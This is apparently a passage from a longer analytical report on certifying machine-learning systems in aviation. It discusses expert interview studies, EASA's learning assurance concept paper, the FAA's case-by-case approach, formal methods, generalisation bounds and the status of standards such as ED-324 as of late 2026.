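Davis's interviewees complained a lot about regulators in 2013, but only one of them worked for a regulator. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, five of them in the public sector. The regulators in this group had their own worries, especially about the speed of change. A smaller study from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg followed in May 2026. Both studies were about AI, and the interviewees mostly discussed machine learning.

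### Ten experts and eleven risks

Of Hayes and Skogstad's other five interviewees, three worked in industry and two at universities. Four of the ten specialised in human factors, three in avionics and three in software. Eight were in Europe. The ten had worked for an average of 31 years, including 22 in aviation.

The interviews lasted about an hour. They began with the reasons for aviation's good safety record and moved on to how AI might change the industry's thinking and practices. From the answers, Hayes and Skogstad listed eleven risks, ranging from pilots losing their skills to uncertainty about who is responsible for a bad decision. Certification is one of the eleven, so the evidence on it consists of a few quotations.

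The paper describes a cautious starting point in which aircraft may carry AI only in systems that are not safety-critical, and the AI may not learn during a flight. An airline can collect data in flight, but the manufacturer can use it to change the software only through further development and recertification.

### A light bulb, a limit and a paradox

Most of the ten interviewees thought some form of certification would still be possible. One compared an ML component to a light bulb or a screw. An aircraft designer knows a bulb's mean time between failures and decides whether that is good enough, and could treat a network the same way. This interviewee accepted that nobody can explain a network's output in the traditional way, but said engineers can know its performance characteristics. Hayes and Skogstad quote the same person among the regulators, so the suggestion seems to come from someone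 who would have to approve such a component.

A failure rate is harder to determine for a network than for a light bulb. Suppose a network that finds the runway fails on one approach in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in snow. An airline with snow on 1% of its approaches will have about 1.5 failures per 1,000 approaches, while one with snow on 20% will have nearly 11. Bulbs also fail sooner in some conditions, but engineers usually know which ones. A performance figure for a network is useful only with a description of where and when it applies.

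Another interviewee, apparently also a regulator, suggested constraining what the AI can do so that its results stay within expected limits. For a network that recommends a cruising altitude, a few lines of ordinary code could reject anything above the aircraft's ceiling. Engineers can verify that code by conventional means, and it would block a recommendation of 60,000 feet but not one of 31,000 feet when the right answer is 37,000. That mistake mostly wastes fuel, but a network that steers the aircraft could cause an accident while staying within its permitted range.

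One interviewee thought the industry was asking the wrong question. They saw a "deep paradox" in certifying a system in advance when its behaviour is designed to evolve, and asked whether it made sense to try.

I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the comparison with a light bulb assumes a network that stays the same after approval, and the paradox concerns one that keeps learning. A frozen network avoids the paradox, but it doesn't address the sceptical interviewee's other point, that certification and procedures cover only a limited number of situations even for conventional aircraft. The interviewee called the general belief that they guarantee safety a "social hypocrisy".

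### Retraining faster than anyone can look back

Even a frozen network changes when it is retrained. One interviewee said that each round of training or fine-tuning could create hazards that did not exist in earlier versions, or that nobody had considered. Another contrasted this with current practice, where certified logic will be the same in ten years.

All the regulators in the study spoke of pressure from the pace of development. One described a component that a manufacturer researches, tests and qualifies for five years and then leaves alone unless something goes badly wrong. This regulator expected new versions of AI to arrive before anyone had time to assess how the previous one performed in real life.

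A rough calculation suggests that this worry is realistic. Suppose a regulator wants evidence from service that a network gives a dangerous output less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flight hours without such an output, which is a year of flying for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If the supplier releases a retrained network every three months, no version stays in service long enough. Hours from one version count toward the next only if somebody can show that the two behave alike.

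Accident investigations could face a similar problem. One interviewee considered it almost impossible to work backwards from an undesirable outcome and find the change to the algorithm or the training that would prevent it.

### Emergencies that are missing from the data

Several interviewees worried about rare events, because airlines and air traffic controllers mostly record normal operations. One interviewee did not know how an AI agent could help in an abnormal situation if it had never seen one.

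The interviewee who had compared networks to light bulbs went further, saying that people learn the rule for regular verbs and memorise the irregular ones, whereas machine learning turns everything into rules and does not remember the special cases. This claim is too strong, since language models conjugate irregular verbs without difficulty. But training does little to correct a network's errors on rare cases, because those errors hardly affect its overall accuracy. Engineers can give rare examples more weight in training, if they have any.

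Some emergencies may produce no data to record. One interviewee noted that sensors miss a lot of what happens in an emergency. For instance, a pilot might smell burning, which would not appear in the flight data.

Interviewees also said that some AI specialists from other industries don't realise how much rare cases matter in aviation, and leave them out of a design until a regulator raises them. Davis's interviewees, by contrast, had complained that officials knew too little about formal methods.

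### Six interviews from Johannesburg

The Witwatersrand study, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), combines a review of standards and research with six interviews. The interviewees were a senior avionics engineer on military aircraft programmes, a certification specialist, a system safety practitioner, a project manager responsible for verification and validation, an academic who researches AI for aerospace, and a machine learning engineer. They had about 8 to 25 years of experience. None was described as a regulator.

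In five prompts, the interviewers asked how current standards address AI or fail to, what makes it hard to assure safety over a system's whole life, what evidence would be enough for certification, what the practical obstacles are, and what changes the interviewees expected or wanted.

Interviewees said that nobody properly oversees an AI system once it is in service, and that a model that keeps learning would need continuous verification or recertification. One proposed an ongoing "assurance auditor". Another would start with systems that no longer learn and build confidence from there.

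Monitoring is easier to require than to carry out, because a monitor can detect that the inputs have changed since training, but it can detect wrong outputs only if somebody eventually learns the right answer. Mechanics can check a network's prediction of when a bearing will wear out by inspecting the bearing after they remove it. But nobody may ever be able to check the advice a network gives a pilot during an emergency, because nobody knows what would have happened if the pilot had done something else.

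The interviewees wanted datasets that engineers can trace, open records of training, and validation under real operating conditions. One insisted on representative real-world data, "not just simulated". That demand conflicts with the worry about rare events such as engine fires, which airlines will not cause deliberately to collect training data. A simulator may be the only source of data for the most dangerous situations.

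Participants said that human accountability must remain central and that AI cannot certify itself. Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees disagreed more about accountability. One would hold the AI's designer responsible, as for any other engineering component, while another wanted the pilot or controller to keep making the decisions.

The Witwatersrand study reports that all six interviewees agreed that regulation lags behind and that certification needs better data assurance, explainable systems and continuous monitoring. This is weak evidence of a consensus because the sample was small and recruited through professional networks. The researchers had also identified these themes before the interviews, and some of the prompts presuppose them. One prompt, for example, asks what challenges exist in assuring an AI system over its life, which assumes that there are some. The researchers could also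 use the answers to support the certification framework they propose, which is built around continuous monitoring.

Interviewees said that project leads sometimes avoid AI altogether and use deterministic logic because it is easier to certify. The study lists this under cultural resistance, but it may also be good engineering if the deterministic logic works about as well.

### Nobody mentions formal methods

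Neither paper reports any interviewee mentioning formal methods. This means little in Hayes and Skogstad's case because they asked about safety in general, four of their ten interviewees were human factors specialists, and they printed only short extracts of the interviews.

The Witwatersrand study's interview summary does not mention formal methods either. This omission is slightly more informative, because the interviewers asked what forms of data, testing or validation would be sufficient, and all six interviewees worked in engineering or AI research. They answered with datasets, training records and real-world validation. Elsewhere, the paper lists DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, among the existing guidance for aircraft software. But the interview summary is only five short paragraphs long, and the "lack of verification tools" it reports as a barrier could include formal tools.

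Neither study reports the complaint about unclear credit for formal methods that Davis recorded for conventional software. The Witwatersrand interviewees complained more broadly that existing standards give no specific guidance on adaptive AI. Readers can check this complaint against the regulators' own documents.

### EASA's learning assurance

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects to ask of companies. The paper covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Its central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to show that a company has found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the resulting component performs well enough on new inputs.

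Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), explain how EASA turns this into a W by adding data and training. For a camera network that finds the runway, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company writes down what the network must do and under which conditions, such as daylight approaches with at least five kilometres' visibility. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain.
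2. Engineers collect and label images, check that they represent those conditions, and set some aside for the final test.
3. Before training starts, the team chooses the type of network and the levels of error, stability and robustness it will accept. It also confirms that the network will not learn in service.
4. The team trains the network and records the results.
5. Testers run the network on the reserved images, including difficult conditions such as fog and inputs designed to mislead it. If the team retrains the network because of the results, it may need a new set of test images.
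6. Engineers convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not damaged it.
7. The team repeats the tests on the converted network and reviews whether the data and the tests covered all the conditions.

EASA states that it will not accept applications involving learning in service at this stage. This settles part of the argument among Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees, one of whom called such an evolving system a paradox.

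The concept paper also gives partial guidance on how many combinations of conditions the data should cover, which the Swedish perception engineers could not say. EASA expects companies to evaluate performance for all pairs of the parameters that define the operating conditions. Suppose there are five parameters, such as weather, light and runway type, with four values each, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the rule means the same as in ordinary software testing, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values at least once. Testing only those 16 could miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as snow, low sun and an unlit runway.

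Under another EASA rule, the test set for safety-related applications should share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two neighbouring frames of a video are different data points, so the random split that caused a data leak at a carmaker would still satisfy this rule. However, EASA also wants the test set to be allocated independently, which would give an assessor grounds to object.

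### Where EASA expects proofs to help

In its concept paper, EASA calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance for robustness in adverse conditions, but says that current methods appear to be limited to local evaluations, such as proofs about small changes to a single image. EASA suggests using the tools to search for inputs that fool the network and adding those to the training data. This is reasonable, but it uses the tools to generate better tests rather than proofs.

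EASA is more definite about converting the trained network for use on the aircraft. It expects companies will need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to show that the conversion has preserved the network's properties. Elsewhere it mentions running the same test data through the original and converted networks, so a proof may not be the only acceptable evidence.

The single neuron from earlier, max(0, 2a − b), illustrates such a proof. Suppose training produced weights of 1.96 and −1.03, and the engineers rounded them to 2 and −1 to suit a small computer.

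- Before the ReLU, the two versions differ by (2a − b) − (1.96a − 1.03b) = 0.04a + 0.03b.
- With a and b between 0 and 1, that difference is never more than 0.07.
- The ReLU cannot widen it, so the outputs differ by at most 0.07 for every possible input.

If the team set a tolerance of 0.1, this proves the rounding is acceptable. Running the test data through both versions would show that only for the inputs in the test set.

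The proof needs no definition of a runway or a pedestrian, because "gives the same answer as the trained network, within 0.1" is already precise. But it does not show whether the trained network was any good. The tools are also not quite ready, because the standard query language for neural network verifiers can refer to only one network at a time. Engineers have to work around that, for example by joining the two networks into one.

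### Trying to meet the objectives

EASA asks companies to provide "generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network may perform in service than it did in training. The concept paper gives a classic formula. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how complicated the family of models is. The formula works tolerably for a very simple model. With d = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. For a neural network, d could easily be a million. With the same million examples, the bound becomes 83 percentage points, so a network that was right 99% of the time in training might be right 16% of the time in service. Bringing the bound back down to 1.1 points would take about 100 billion examples.

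EASA admits that the bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests bounds that depend only on testing. A standard one is √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), where N is the number of fresh test examples. With 10,000 of them, the gap is at most 1.2 points, regardless of the network's size. That might be tight enough for an advisory tool, but it is far too loose for a function in which one failure in a million is too many. Both formulas also assume that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as in the data, so the problem with snow applies here too.

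EASA launched a two-year project, MLEAP, with European Union funding to find practical methods for the harder objectives. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that makes tools for checking AI. They used three applications: transcribing air traffic control instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. The target for transcription was a word error rate of 10%, or an average of one wrong word in a ten-word instruction.

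Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. They hoped to find methods that would measure each factor separately, but none of the methods they tested could do this for even some of the factors, and all gave fuzzy information that an expert had to interpret. Their experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful. They still considered the results encouraging because they had to dismiss only a few methods. They also warn that some measures underlying generalisation bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so a company could choose the network with the better bound and get worse performance.

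The most direct evidence on formal methods comes from ForMuLA, a project in which EASA and Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. They reported in April 2023 that formal methods could help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour against several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks and machine learning in general.

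Predicting bearing life is a favourable case for verification. The network calculates a number from measurements with a physical meaning, so engineers can write properties that it must satisfy. For example, they might require that the predicted life never rises when vibration increases and nothing else changes. Nobody can write an equivalent rule about the pixels of a runway image. The output also goes to maintenance staff on the ground rather than to a pilot in flight. Collins and EASA both had an interest in showing that the approach could work, but they were open about its limits.

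### The FAA's case-by-case approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as starting with standards and the American one as starting with applications. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a strategy rather than requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. The FAA intends to start with learned AI in functions where a failure would do little harm and to expand as it gains experience. Where existing methods are clearly inadequate, the agency settles the matter with each applicant in a document called an issue paper.

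Collins Aerospace has been through this process with a network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because the pilot makes the decision, so the function was at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process, along with test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. They agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins.

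A company can therefore get credit for evidence about a neural network, at least at Level D. But the altitude network is easier to check than a pedestrian detector. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. The drone collision-avoidance network in MLEAP also has known answers, because it imitates a table of them. Networks like these avoid most of the difficulty with requirements.

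The low rating also depends on pilots treating the recommendation as advice. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees called it naive to rely on the line between certified and uncertified systems in the cockpit. The interviewee said that pilots are told not to use uncertified systems as a primary source of information but do so anyway because those systems are "much more sexy".

EASA can also apply its concept paper to individual companies' applications before there are formal rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will not at first accept machine learning at the two most critical levels, and it does not relax its requirements even when the network is only a small part of a larger system. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview describes AI assistance for aircrew as something companies are exploring, and lists no approvals.

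### What changed in 2026

The regulators and standards bodies published several drafts between August 2025 and the end of 2026, but apparently no final rules for machine learning.

| Document | Latest step | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Usable guidance, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed on 3 June 2026, comments closed on 12 August | Draft |
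| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Published 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | No newer version apparent |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Public consultation in August and September 2025 | Apparently unpublished |

EASA (2026) says that the proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. It also explores advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. A company can use reinforcement learning to train a system in a simulator and then freeze it before it enters service, so the new scope does not by itself mean that EASA will accept aircraft that keep learning.

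The November 2025 proposal, a response to the EU's AI Act, would turn parts of this thinking into detailed specifications. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. In a September 2026 overview for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not a second.

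SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a committee set up in 2019. It is meant to set out a process for machine learning that regulators can recognise, roughly as DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026 EUROCAE still counted the standard among almost 150 that it was developing, and the two bodies do not appear to have published it since. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for two of the accompanying documents, a report of supporting information and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

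### Is credit still unclear?

For neural networks, the complaint was still justified in late 2026. DO-333 specifies which tests a proof can replace in conventional aircraft software and what a company must do in exchange. EASA's concept paper has no equivalent provision for networks in its guidance on robustness. It calls for test cases and describes formal methods as promising, so a company that produces a proof should expect to run the tests as well. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, states more broadly that no regulatory guidelines cover which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives.

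Credit may still be possible even though the route to it is unclear. Airbus was in a similar position under DO-178B, when it negotiated credit for its proofs before a supplement existed. Collins has negotiated something similar for a neural network, although the evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list covers data, training and tests and does not mention a formal proof. A small company without Collins's experience of certification would probably find such a negotiation much harder.

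EASA's September overview says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. An AI system that writes proofs for a separate program to check seems to fit that description. A company using one might then have to qualify only the checker, which could help with the cost of proofs. The overview is a conference paper and not a rule, so the company would still have to ask EASA.

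The publication of ED-324 may not quickly settle how much a proof about a neural network counts towards certification. The FAA took nineteen months to recognise DO-333. If ED-324 came out in January 2027 and recognition took as long, companies would wait until August 2028, and they would benefit only if the standard addressed how much such proofs count.
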